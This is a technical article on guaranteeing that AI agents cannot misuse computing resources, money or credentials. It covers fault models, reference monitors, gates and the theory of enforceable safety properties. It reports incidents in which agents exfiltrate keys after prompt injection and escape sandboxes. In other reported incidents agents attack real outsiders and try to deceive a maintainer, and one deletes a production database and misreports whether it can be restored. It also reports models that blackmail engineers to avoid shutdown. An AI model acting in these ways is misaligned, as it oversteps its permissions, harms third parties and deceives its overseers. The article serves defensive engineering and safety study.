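# Guarantees against malfunctioning or adversary-controlled AI agents that exploit system resources

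## What can go wrong with an agent and what a guarantee says

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions on a computer through tools such as a command line, web browser or file editor. It needs access to resources that cost money or that other people also need, including processor time, storage, network capacity, passwords and accounts. An agent can waste these resources, seize them, or use them for a purpose their owner never approved. This may happen because its software is wrong, the hardware it runs on fails, or an outsider has gained control of it.

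Computer security has long dealt with untrustworthy programs by limiting them from outside. For an AI agent, a *policy* states precisely which actions the agent may, must or must not carry out. *Enforcement* means making the policy hold without the agent's consent or cooperation, and the component that does this is the *enforcer*.

### Origins in mobile-agent research

The problem is older than language models. In the 1990s and around 2000, several research groups and companies built *mobile agents*, programs that stopped on one machine, travelled across the network with their data and state, and resumed on another. An agent could search a distant document collection on the host machine and return with only the results, but the host had to run code written by strangers.

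*D'Agents* (Gray, Kotz and colleagues, 1998) describes one such system and divides its security into four related problems. The first is protecting the machine, which requires the host to establish who owns the agent, set resource limits on that basis and enforce them. Protecting other agents is largely part of the same task, because an agent that can neither subvert the communication mechanism nor hold excessive resources cannot affect another agent unless that agent chooses to deal with it. Protecting the agent from the machine is much harder. Without hardware support, a host can do whatever it likes with a program it is executing, so others can only check for tampering afterwards and keep valuable secrets off untrusted machines. The fourth problem is protecting a group of machines, since an agent may take little from any single host and still exhaust the network. If an agent creates two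 children on different machines, and each descendant does the same, the tenth generation alone has 1,024 members.

Other projects of the period, including the KAoS policy system and the NOMADS resource controls, concentrated on parts of this. Accidents were a concern as well as malice. Gray and colleagues point out that even on a closed network with trusted users, a misprogrammed agent can accidentally do significant damage.

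Hosts of earlier mobile agents decided what to allow mainly by checking an agent's digital signature and looking up its owner. A language-model agent often has a known and trustworthy owner, but the web pages, documents and code it reads can come from anyone, so a signature on the agent does not establish whose instructions it will follow.

### The resources at stake

A software team might run a coding agent on a shared server. The agent can run shell commands as a human user would, and it has the key to a paid API, an outside service that bills the team for each request. Another tenant on the server runs a web service that must answer every request within two seconds.

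The agent has access to processor time, memory, disk space, network capacity, credentials, the money behind the API key and perhaps time on a graphics processor (GPU). Misusing them causes different kinds of harm. Processor time becomes available again as soon as the agent stops, but memory and disk space stay occupied until someone frees them. Money spent on API calls is gone. Once an outsider has a copy of a credential, the team can only revoke it and hope that nobody has used it yet.

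For the first kind of misuse, taking too much, Gray and colleagues distinguish access rights (such as whether an agent may read a file), limits on total consumption (such as total processor time) and limits on consumption per unit of time. The tenant in the example depends on the third kind. An agent allowed ten processor-hours in total can use them on all processor cores at once and, without exceeding its allowance, make the neighbouring service miss its two-second deadline for as long as the burst lasts. Gray and colleagues' own system had no limit of this kind. It capped total processor time, the number of child agents and the size of files, but not the share of the processor an agent could occupy at a given moment. They wanted better support from the operating system for limiting that share.

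An agent can also misuse resources while staying within its limits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security firms, describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A malicious instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and then run `ping`, a harmless-looking network test that it could run without human approval. The keys left the machine inside the address lookup that `ping` performs. The traffic was too small for any quota on network use to catch. To tell a legitimate lookup from a theft, an enforcer needs some information about what the bytes contain and where they came from, in addition to counts of bytes and seconds.

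### Three sources of failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sorts the faults that can affect a computer system into 31 likely combinations of characteristics. These fall into three overlapping groups: faults that arise during development, faults that affect hardware, and faults that reach the system from outside while it is in use. Malicious faults occur in more than one group, since a developer can plant a trapdoor and an intruder can break in. A coarser division is enough for an agent.

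*Software error* covers mistakes that nobody intended. The coding agent may write a test script that restarts itself after each failure and leaves the earlier copy running, until hundreds of copies fill the server's memory. The language model may misread its task and delete the wrong directory.

A *hardware fault* is physical. A memory chip flips a bit, and a spending counter that stood at 40 dollars now stands at 8.

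An agent is under *hostile control* when an attacker decides what it does. This usually happens through *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. An attacker might also have tampered with the model before the team installed it.

An agent that pursues a prohibited goal without an outsider's involvement doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the same requirements whether a prohibited action stems from manipulation, model error or misaligned objectives. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents bypassed their isolation during internal evaluations and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A guarantee should treat such an agent like one under hostile control, because it too can search for the weak point in whatever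 confines it.

The division between malfunction and attack matters because failure rates describe random faults but not adversaries. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook chapter on computer security, observes that natural events cause component failures at rates beyond human control, whereas attackers have motives and respond to incentives. If three computers perform the same calculation and the majority result counts, and each independently gives a wrong answer once in a thousand runs, then at least two are wrong in about three runs per million. This large improvement depends entirely on the errors being independent. An attack that compromises one copy would probably compromise the others, as Schneider notes, so three identical copies may be no better than one against an attacker with a working method.

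Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes the hostile case as programming a machine that gives subtly wrong answers at the most inconvenient moment. Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* contrasts this with "Murphy's computer", where errors are random.

Software errors lie somewhere between the two. A bug takes effect only when a triggering input arrives, so its failure rate depends on the inputs. In ordinary use that input may arrive once a year, which a team can reasonably live with, but an attacker who knows the bug can supply it immediately. Avizienis and colleagues note that an external fault can usually do harm only where the system already has a vulnerability, typically an ordinary programming mistake such as a missing check on the length of an input. The hostile case therefore includes innocent errors in an enforcer.

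### The form of a guarantee

If the adversary picks the worst case, a statement about average behaviour is of little use. A guarantee has to cover every behaviour within a stated range, and its general form is:

**For every behaviour in fault model F, if assumptions A hold, then property P holds.**

A guarantee has the form A ⇒ P(*b*) for all *b* ∈ F. The fault model F is the set of failures or hostile behaviours that the guarantee covers. The assumptions A concern everything else, such as the hardware, the operating system and the people who configure it. P is what the owner wants. *Blueprint for a Science of Cybersecurity* (Schneider, 2011) proposes that security research should look for laws of much the same form, each linking a class of defences to the policies they enforce and the attacks they withstand.

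A complete version of the claim "the agent cannot spend more than 50 dollars a day on the API" might be that a separate program, called a gateway, holds the API key, adds it to each outgoing request, and refuses any request whose maximum price would push the day's total over 50 dollars.

- F: any sequence of commands that the agent's user account can issue.
- A: no copy of the key exists outside the gateway, the operating system keeps the agent out of the gateway's memory and files, the gateway counts correctly, and its price list matches the provider's.
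- P: charges to the key never exceed 50 dollars in a day.

Without F, a developer could make the same claim after placing a counter inside the agent's own API tool and leaving the key in a configuration file. The counter stops an agent that calls the tool in an endless loop by mistake, but not one that reads the file and contacts the API directly from the shell. Both developers would use the same sentence, so a customer could not tell which product was on offer.

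If the provider doubles its prices overnight, the gateway still works as designed, but the bill reaches 100 dollars. If the guarantee leaves out A, the written list of assumptions, nobody can tell whether the guarantee was false or didn't apply to that case. Avizienis and colleagues therefore expect a dependability and security specification to identify the expected classes of faults and the environment of use, and they warn that the specification can itself contain omissions.

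Kopetz (2004) gives the engineering reasons for a precise fault hypothesis, his term for the stated faults and the assumptions about them. Without one, designers do not know which faults to handle, and certifiers do not know what to test. He also asks for an estimate of how likely reality is to depart from the hypothesis, and for a fallback strategy in case it does. The estimate matters because a proof justifies only as much confidence in P as there is in A. If the proof is sound, then for behaviours inside F the probability that P holds is at least the probability that A holds. If A fails, the proof supports no conclusion.

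Weaker assumptions are therefore better, other things being equal. Schneider agrees, but notes that algorithms that assume less are often slower and more complicated, and that some functions are impossible without certain assumptions. He adds that any means of violating an assumption is itself an attack. This point matters a great deal for agents. Suppose a monitoring program on the shared server measures the tenant's response times and slows the agent down when they approach two seconds. This assumes that the monitor gets processor time when it needs it. An agent that floods the machine with work may delay the monitor along with the tenant, and the protection then fails just when the tenant needs it.

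### The trusted computing base

Many of the assumptions in A are that some component works correctly. The *trusted computing base* is the set of all hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee depends on the component, whether or not the component is trustworthy.

In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the trusted components of an agent system include the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the *reference monitor*, which is the part of the enforcer that permits or rejects each action. The paper makes no assumption about how the model behaves and treats it as a potential attacker of these components, much as an operating system has to withstand any request a hostile program sends. In the spending example, the processor, the operating system, the gateway and its price list are trusted, but the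 agent is not.

*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, is a useful illustration because it lists its assumptions openly, so readers can question each one. It assumes that the hardware isolation works, that the system's core is small enough to be formally verified or intensively audited, that nobody has broken the cryptography, and that policies and human approvals come from a trusted source. It does not assume that the agent is trustworthy or that a language model can reliably recognise malicious instructions.

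Schneider describes enforcement as relocating trust. Whoever runs a program under a reference monitor relies on the monitor instead of the program. This is worthwhile when the monitor is much simpler than the program. A gateway that adds up prices may be a few hundred lines that a person can read, whereas nobody can inspect a large language model that way.

The gain disappears if the monitor is itself a language model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that agent systems are in practice built with a model inside the trusted computing base, which makes the base probabilistic. If a monitor denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred would be about 63%, and an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it. The paper considers provable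 defences on such a foundation challenging and perhaps impossible. Because it describes how agents are built now, it doesn't contradict the other paper's position that the model should be outside the base.

The policy is the least technical part of the trusted computing base and perhaps the easiest to get wrong. A reference monitor applies the rules it has, and according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, verifying that those rules capture what users and owners intended is an open research problem. If someone on the team types 500 instead of 50 as the spending limit in the gateway's configuration, the agent can spend ten times what the team meant to allow even though every component works correctly.

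## Why an agent's own compliance guarantees nothing

The easiest way to impose a policy on an agent is to tell the agent about it. The team with the shared server could write "never spend more than 50 dollars a day on the API" into the coding agent's instructions, and on most days the agent would probably comply. This is *voluntary compliance*, meaning that the agent follows a policy by reading it, understanding it and acting on it.

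A guarantee that relies on the agent's voluntary compliance is empty. If the guarantee has the form A ⇒ P, where A is the set of assumptions and P is the policy, the agent's obedience becomes part of A. The claim then reduces to "the policy holds if the agent follows the policy", which is true of every program, including malicious ones. The fault model therefore excludes the behaviours the team wanted protection against.

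### Norms and policies

Researchers working on software agents drew this distinction well before language models. In *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS*, Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues (2003) present KAoS, a set of services for writing, administering and enforcing policies on agents in military and space applications. They wanted assurance that agents would stay within set bounds even when buggy or malicious, and compared two traditions for providing it.

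In most multi-agent systems, *norms* are rules that designers fix in advance or that each agent learns and adopts through its own deliberation. Incentives and sanctions encourage compliance. *Policies* come from a recognised authority, which can introduce or withdraw them while the system runs. They bind even an agent that has not agreed to them and may not know they exist, and the enforcement mechanism tries to stop harmful actions before they happen.

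A sanction works only on an agent that can foresee it, would rather avoid it and can change its behaviour accordingly. A test script that keeps restarting itself meets none of these conditions. An attacker who steers somebody else's agent can satisfy them, but the sanction falls on the agent or its owner rather than the attacker. Punishment also comes too late to recover spent money or make a leaked password secret again. In the theory of denial of service, a user agreement is an agreement among users to give back resources they have finished with. It too relies on the users' own compliance unless something outside them enforces it.

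KAoS therefore places its controls in the platform on which the agents run. These controls were meant to cover any component, however it was written, even if its programmers had never heard of KAoS. In an experiment by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one policy forbade members of a headquarters group to send unencrypted messages to anyone outside the group. The policy applied to agents in the group even if they had no information about it.

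Bradshaw and colleagues do not claim that such mechanisms prevent every unwanted event. They describe bounding agents' autonomy "insofar as is possible" and acting before the harm "wherever possible". A platform can withhold an unencrypted message, but it cannot prevent harm from an action that no policy covers.

Bradshaw and colleagues also trace the wish for built-in rules to Isaac Asimov's stories, in which laws built into a robot's brain make it physically unable to disobey, and the plots show how hard those laws are to apply. Later researchers proposed putting safety conditions into agents' own learning and planning. Bradshaw and colleagues group these proposals with the norms because the infrastructure around the agent does nothing to enforce either.

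### System prompts, instruction files and training

The same is true of the usual ways of giving rules to a language model. An operator can write them into the *system prompt*, the text the model receives before the user's request. Coding agents also read *instruction files*, which a team keeps next to its code to record conventions and prohibitions. Developers teach other rules by *training*, which rewards acceptable behaviour until the model behaves that way without a reminder.

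The model receives system prompts and instruction files as text, along with the web pages, documents and program output it reads later, and computes its next action from all of it together. It is trained to favour the operator's text over a stranger's, but this is only a tendency, which prompt injection exploits. Trained-in behaviour needs no text at run time, but it covers only what the developers thought of, which will not include one team's 50-dollar limit. Nobody can read the finished model's parameters to check that a rule is there and has no exceptions.

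The effect of a system prompt depends on the agent adopting it, as with a norm. An operator may well regard the prompt as a policy in the sense of KAoS, since somebody with authority wrote it and can change it at any time. Anthropic's documentation for its managed agents states that model behaviour is not a security control, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), a Brazilian news report. The documentation warns that an agent may try another route after being blocked.

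### What compliance depends on

An agent complies with a rule only if it receives the rule, understands both the rule and the situation, applies the rule when it acts, gives the rule priority over its task, and issues the command it decided on. A failure at any of these steps is enough to cause a violation.

Some agents never receive the rule, or lose it. A long session can push early instructions out of the text the model still reads, a damaged disk can make an instruction file unreadable, and an attacker with write access can edit the file. Often the operator didn't write the rule down. This happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security exercises on simulated networks. To measure the models' full capability, AISI had left internet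 access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

Agents acted against real people and organisations 19 times, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The behaviour continued from 25 July until general network monitoring detected it on 28 July.

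Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI explains that it had not been clear that models needed such an instruction after *alignment training*, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend. It is unknown whether this instruction would have prevented the incident. In some runs, a faulty task prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others the agent behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed for the intended solution. AISI concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

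An agent that has the rule may still misjudge the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake made that description false. A rule against attacking real systems does little to restrain an agent that believes every system is simulated. An attacker can cause the same error deliberately by planting a false description. Anthropic observes in an account of agent risks that more capable models misread situations less often, but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

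Agents also fail to apply rules they have received. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using a simulated airline service desk from the benchmark τ²-bench. The agent receives the airline's policy as text, including the conditions for cancelling a booking, and has tools that change the booking database. These tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids, so compliance depends entirely on the agent.

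Reddy and colleagues ran 50 tasks five times each with GPT-4o mini, a small model that is old by 2026 standards. It succeeded in 29.6% of the runs, and it succeeded all five times on only 8% of the tasks. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error, so an operator would have seen an orderly transcript and a job that looked finished.

They then placed *gates* in front of the tools. A gate is a short deterministic program that checks a proposed change against the database and one written rule, and rejects the change if it breaks the rule. With four gates, success rose to 42.0%, and a repeat with fifteen new runs per task gave almost the same gain. Success for GPT-5.2, a stronger model, rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues call this result suggestive because they did not replicate it.

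The gates rejected at least one action in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs, so the stronger model was still attempting forbidden changes. That count probably overstates how often it did so, because some rejections were mistaken. In an audit across runs, the cancellation gate was right all 161 times it fired, but the baggage gate was right only 2 times out of 42. The test system also let an action through if the gate checking it crashed.

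In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. The weaker models solved it in 16 of 16 attempts with gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them, because the gate looks up the booking and ignores the customer's account of it. The study shows that these agents complied unreliably, but Reddy and colleagues did not test whether more forceful prompting would have helped on the tasks without deception.

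The same kind of failure occurred in a live system in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the programming platform Replit and had told it to change nothing without his permission. By his published account, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, and then wrongly told him that a rollback would not work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced an automatic separation of development and production databases. This removes the agent's access to live data during development, so it works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

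An agent can also know a rule, see that it applies and put its task first. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how models reacted in three of the Anthropic incidents when signs emerged that the targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised production systems and continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would amount to a real attack, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped, though later than Anthropic wanted. No outsider was involved in these incidents, but an attacker can cause the same failure by giving the agent a different goal, either through prompt injection or by tampering with the model's training.

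An agent can make the right decision and the wrong command can still run, because a bug in one of its tools or a flipped bit in memory can alter the command after the agent has chosen it. Giving the agent better instructions doesn't prevent either fault.

A limit outside the agent avoids this chain. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, quotes Anthropic's example that credentials that never enter the agent's isolated environment cannot leak from it, whether through a user, the model or an attacker.

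### What a low violation rate is worth

An operator might accept all this and reply that violations are rare. Suppose an agent breaks a policy in 0.1% of its actions, independently each time. With a violation rate of *p* per action, the chance of at least one violation in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A busy coding agent can run a thousand commands in a few days. For the chance of at least one violation among them to be only 1%, the agent's violation rate would have to be about one in 100,000 commands.

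Such a rate is hard to establish by testing. After *n* independent trials without a violation, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where the left side is the probability of seeing no violations in *n* trials. Because ln 0.05 ≈ −3, the bound is about 3/*n*. It therefore takes about 300 trials without a violation to support a rate below 1%, and about 300,000 to support a rate below one in 100,000.

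In AISI's exercise, the five models with no recorded violations had 44 runs between them, or about nine each. The approximation 3/*n* is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 28% for a model with nine clean runs. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, about 21%, so nine clean runs can't rule out an equally high rate. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public view, and later agents found and used them.

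With an adversary, both calculations lose their meaning, because *p* is an average over situations:

*p* = Σ D(*x*) · v(*x*)

Here D(*x*) is the share of situations of type *x* in the agent's work, and v(*x*) is the probability that the agent breaks the policy in such a situation. An adversary who controls the inputs chooses *x*, so the relevant probability is the largest v(*x*), which can be high even when the average is very low.

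Suppose an agent always commits a violation in one type of situation, which makes up a thousandth of its ordinary work, and never in any other. Its average violation rate is 0.1%. A tester who samples 300 situations at random has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of missing the bad type, and would then report a rate below 1%. An attacker who has found that type succeeds on every attempt. A guarantee would require that no situation ever triggers a violation (v(*x*) = 0 for every *x*), and no number of sampled situations can show that.

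An agent's average violation rate can be misleading even when nobody is attacking, because it includes cases where the agent had little opportunity to commit the violation. After the first incidents came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four known cases at that level of severity, a rate of less than one in a hundred million. But a first automatic scan had flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts for signs of internet access, and the other 98% provide very little evidence of what an agent does once it has a connection it should not have. Anthropic also writes that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

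### How far instructions and training help

Anthropic has since measured what explicit rules achieve when an agent has the opportunity to break them. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks inside *sandboxes*, isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks a program can reach. They deliberately weakened each sandbox and placed something useful for the task outside it. The Argentine press report *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (Infobae, 2026) describes more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes, each with an easily found flaw. Some tasks could not be finished from inside the sandbox. Some prompts stressed urgency or thoroughness, but none gave permission to leave.

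Four recent models looked or reached outside in 21 to 32% of the scenarios. In 0.6 to 1.6%, they went on to use what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Two earlier models, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5, did so in 12.7% and 25.8%.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the system prompt. One rule banned the use of credentials unrelated to the task, and another required the agent to stop and report when the task needed access it lacked. With these additions, models reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96% less often. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, a French technology report, gives the remaining rate as about 2% or less for the newest models and nearly a quarter of the scenarios for Mythos 5.

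That is a large effect for a few sentences of text. But an agent with a 2% rate still has an even chance of going outside at least once in 35 such scenarios, if they are independent. Anthropic itself points out that the rates do not carry over to ordinary work. Everyday rates may well be lower, because the scenarios were unusually tempting and the models ran without the finished products' safeguards. But Sonnet 5.5 showed signs of suspecting a test in 67% of the scenarios, and O'Rahilly and Kaviani cannot tell whether such suspicion made the models more careful. If it did, the models may be less careful in work that does not look like a test.

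Training has had similar success with failures that developers already knew about. In fictional test scenarios, earlier models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic has since trained its models against this behaviour, and its *Teaching Claude why* describes some of the techniques as surprisingly effective. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) documents four further failures in advanced models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting with fraud. Reducing one measured failure evidently does not show how a model will behave in untested scenarios.

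Instructions and training are still worthwhile. The damage from accidental faults depends on how often they happen, so a team whose agent strays a tenth as often will have about a tenth as many problems to fix. An enforcer could not have achieved some of this improvement, because it can only apply rules that someone has stated precisely. For example, "Don't waste the reviewers' time" is a sensible instruction for a coding agent, but it is too vague for a gate to enforce. Reddy and colleagues restrict their gates to rules that a program can decide from the database and the proposed action, which excludes anything that requires legal interpretation or human judgement.

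Researchers who favour norms have long made this case. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) argue that norms are key to human social intelligence and may therefore be essential for artificial agents that work with people. Kafali, Ajmeri and Singh point out that restricting agents' actions to prevent bad outcomes can also hinder good ones, particularly in medical emergencies. For example, a rule that blocks access to patient records may usually be right but wrong when an unconscious patient arrives. An agent with some discretion could handle the exception, but the hospital would then be relying on the agent's judgement.

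An enforcer also causes fewer problems when the agent cooperates. In one of the airline tasks, a gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which never found a permitted alternative and failed all five attempts. The gate prevented the forbidden change, but the agent did not help the customer. Where a person has to approve unusual actions, frequent requests cause fatigue, and the person starts to pay less attention to them. The team with the shared server would therefore benefit from putting the 50-dollar limit in the agent's instructions as well as in the gateway, so that the agent can plan within its budget instead of having requests refused halfway through a job.

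## Which rules can be enforced by blocking actions

The gateway in the spending example can enforce the 50-dollar limit because it can recognise a request that would break the limit before the request leaves the machine, and refusing that request is enough. The team may also want the coding agent to finish its jobs, or the neighbouring web service to answer within two seconds, but refusing an action achieves neither. The rules an enforcer can impose by refusing actions depend on what it can observe, what it can prevent and whether it can postpone anything.

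### Safety and liveness

A *run* is the sequence of actions a program takes. It can be infinite, because some programs, such as web servers, are not meant to stop. A *prefix* is the part of a run up to some point. If an agent reads a file, sends a message and deletes the file, "read, send" is a prefix of that run.

A rule is a *property* if one can tell whether a run of a program obeys it from that run alone. In the 1980s, Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider formally defined two kinds of property. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker restate the definitions in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) to cover both finite and infinite runs. P(σ) means "run σ satisfies the property", and σ ⪯ τ means "run τ begins with σ".

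- *Safety*: for every run σ that violates P, there is a finite σ′ ⪯ σ such that every τ with σ′ ⪯ τ also violates P.
- *Liveness*: for every finite run σ, there is a τ with σ ⪯ τ that satisfies P.

A violation of a safety property therefore happens at a definite point, and nothing later can undo it. Once the day's charges reach $50.01, for example, every continuation of the run violates the spending limit. "The job eventually finishes" is a liveness property, because the agent might still finish however long it has been working. Many practical requirements combine the two, such as finishing the job without spending more than $50.

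A rule can be a safety property in this sense and still allow harm. For example, the rule that an agent may delete files only in alphabetical order is a safety property, no matter how much damage the deletions do.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked what an enforcer can achieve if it watches a program's steps and terminates the program when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls, reference monitors and most protection mechanisms in operating systems belong to this class. Such a monitor knows only the steps of the current run. It does not analyse the program's code, and it cannot tell what the program would have done with other inputs or what it will do next. Schneider derived three requirements from these limits:

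1. The monitor observes a single run, so the policy must be a property, which each run satisfies or violates on its own.
2. The monitor cannot foresee later actions. If the run so far violates the policy, the monitor must stop it even if a later action would have put things right, because the program might end before that action. A policy that such a monitor enforces therefore cannot accept any continuation of a rejected prefix.
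3. The monitor has to reject a bad run at some definite moment, so every violating run must have a finite prefix that already violates the policy.

Every violating run thus has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property. A monitor that can only halt its target enforces only safety properties.

Schneider notes that some safety properties cannot be enforced by blocking actions. For example, "never start a program that would run forever" is a safety property, since the violation happens when the agent starts such a program. But no monitor can enforce exactly this rule, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. Ligatti and colleagues identify one other exception, a policy that even doing nothing violates.

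Schneider's result has two practical consequences. First, a team can write its spending limit and its file rules separately and enforce both by running a monitor for each. Second, a monitor for a strict policy also enforces every weaker policy that the strict one implies. However, the strict policy may also stop harmless runs, and in the extreme case it permits no runs at all.

### An automaton for revoked access

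Schneider describes safety properties with *security automata*, machines that read a run one action at a time. An automaton has states and permitted moves between them. If the current state has no move for the next action, the automaton rejects the run, and the monitor stops the program before that action takes effect.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a July preprint on agents that use tools, considers an assistant that sends email and transfers money for a user. One of the assistant's rules is that it must send nothing after the user revokes its access. The automaton for this rule needs two states, "access valid" and "access revoked", and starts in the first. Revocation moves it from "access valid" to "access revoked", and any other action leaves it in "access valid". In "access revoked", sending has no permitted transition, and every other action leaves the state unchanged.

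Suppose the assistant reads the inbox, sends a reply, loses its access, reads the inbox again and tries to send another reply. The automaton accepts the first four actions and rejects the fifth. It stores a single bit, even if millions of actions pass between the revocation and the attempt to send. The automaton allows reading after revocation, so a team that wants to forbid it has to add a rule.

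### Rules that no halting monitor can enforce

A monitor that can only halt an agent cannot enforce the rule that every job eventually finishes. A running job might still finish later, so no point in the run shows that the rule has been violated. If the monitor stops the agent after an hour, it enforces a different rule, that no job runs longer than an hour.

Rules about *information flow*, which restrict what an observer can learn about a secret, cannot be enforced by blocking actions either, but for a different reason. Suppose an agent has read a salary file and then sends a colleague either "done" or "finished". Either message is harmless in itself, but if the agent sends "done" whenever a certain salary exceeds 100,000 dollars and "finished" otherwise, the colleague learns something about the salary. Detecting this requires knowing what the agent would have sent if the salary had been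 different, which a single run does not reveal. Security researchers call such hidden signals *covert channels*.

Halting some runs can even create a leak. Suppose an agent might send a colleague either "done" or "finished" whatever the salary is, so the colleague learns nothing about the salary from the message. If a monitor stops the runs that pair "done" with a low salary or "finished" with a high one, the colleague can infer the salary band from the message. A safety property can't be violated this way, because removing runs from an acceptable set leaves the set acceptable.

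A monitor can enforce a stricter safety property, such as "send nothing after reading the salary file". This prevents the leak through messages, but it also blocks every harmless message the agent tries to send after reading the file.

### Deadlines and the passing of time

Whether a guarantee of access to a shared resource is a safety property depends on its wording. "Nobody has to wait forever" is not one, because a waiting user might still get access later. In 1984 Virgil Gligor proposed a maximum waiting time instead. Schneider points out that this makes the rule a safety property, because a wait that exceeds the maximum violates the rule permanently. The web service's two-second deadline has this form, but a monitor cannot enforce it by blocking actions.

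Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), divide a system's actions into *controllable* actions, which the monitor can prevent, and *only observable* actions, which it can only record. The main example of an only observable action is the passing of time, which they model as a series of clock ticks that no monitor can prevent.

One of the two rules compared forbids any login for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by counting ticks after each failure and refusing logins until enough have passed. It doesn't need to prevent the failure or the ticks, because only a login can complete a violation.

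The other rule requires a delivery within three time units of every request, unless the system stops in the meantime. After a request and three ticks, the run still complies, because the delivery could come next. If a fourth tick comes first, the run violates the rule, and the monitor could not have prevented that tick. The monitor could prevent violations by refusing every request, but it would then also stop runs in which the delivery would have arrived on time.

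This argument relies on the two standard requirements that an enforcer be *sound*, meaning it prevents every violation, and *transparent*, meaning it does not alter compliant runs. For a policy to have an enforcer that is both, Basin and colleagues require more than ordinary safety. Every violating run must contain a prefix that no continuation can make compliant, and that prefix must not end in an "only observable" action, which the monitor can see but not block. This ensures that the monitor had a chance to block the action that made the violation unavoidable.

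The rule about revoked access meets this requirement. The assistant's enforcer cannot stop the user from revoking access, but it can block the next email. The two-second deadline does not meet it, because the deadline is missed when time passes, which an enforcer cannot block. The team could instead cap the coding agent's share of the processor, which the operating system controls. Whether the web service then answers in time depends on further assumptions, such as how much processing each answer takes.

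### Suppressing and inserting actions

Ligatti and colleagues use *edit automata* to model monitors that can halt a program, suppress an action it attempts, or insert an action on its behalf.

The rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation is not a safety property, because a confirmation may still follow any unconfirmed payment. An edit automaton can nevertheless enforce it by holding back each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releasing the payment followed by the confirmation. If no confirmation ever comes, the automaton never releases the payment, so the outside world observes only payments with confirmations.

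Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce any reasonable *infinite renewal property*. These are the properties for which an infinite run is valid exactly when it has infinitely many valid prefixes. They include every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither.

Holding an action back works only if the agent can continue without its result. If an agent needs the payment's receipt number before it can issue the confirmation, holding back the payment will leave it waiting indefinitely. A monitor can insert a missing action only if it can determine what that action should be. For example, it can release a lock that an agent failed to release, but it cannot write missing code for the agent.

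### Gates in front of irreversible tools

Ray's preprint adapts this theory to agents whose actions take effect immediately and cannot be undone. Its enforcer, a *gate*, receives each proposed action before it takes effect, along with the history of actions already carried out. The gate can allow the action, block it or substitute another. A block has no effect on the outside world and does not end the run, so the agent can propose something else.

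A sound gate never lets through a sequence of actions that violates the policy, whatever the agent proposes. Ray's version of transparency is stricter than that of Ligatti and colleagues. It requires the actions carried out to match the agent's proposals at every step if those proposals comply with the policy. A gate that delays a compliant payment therefore isn't transparent, even if the payment eventually goes out.

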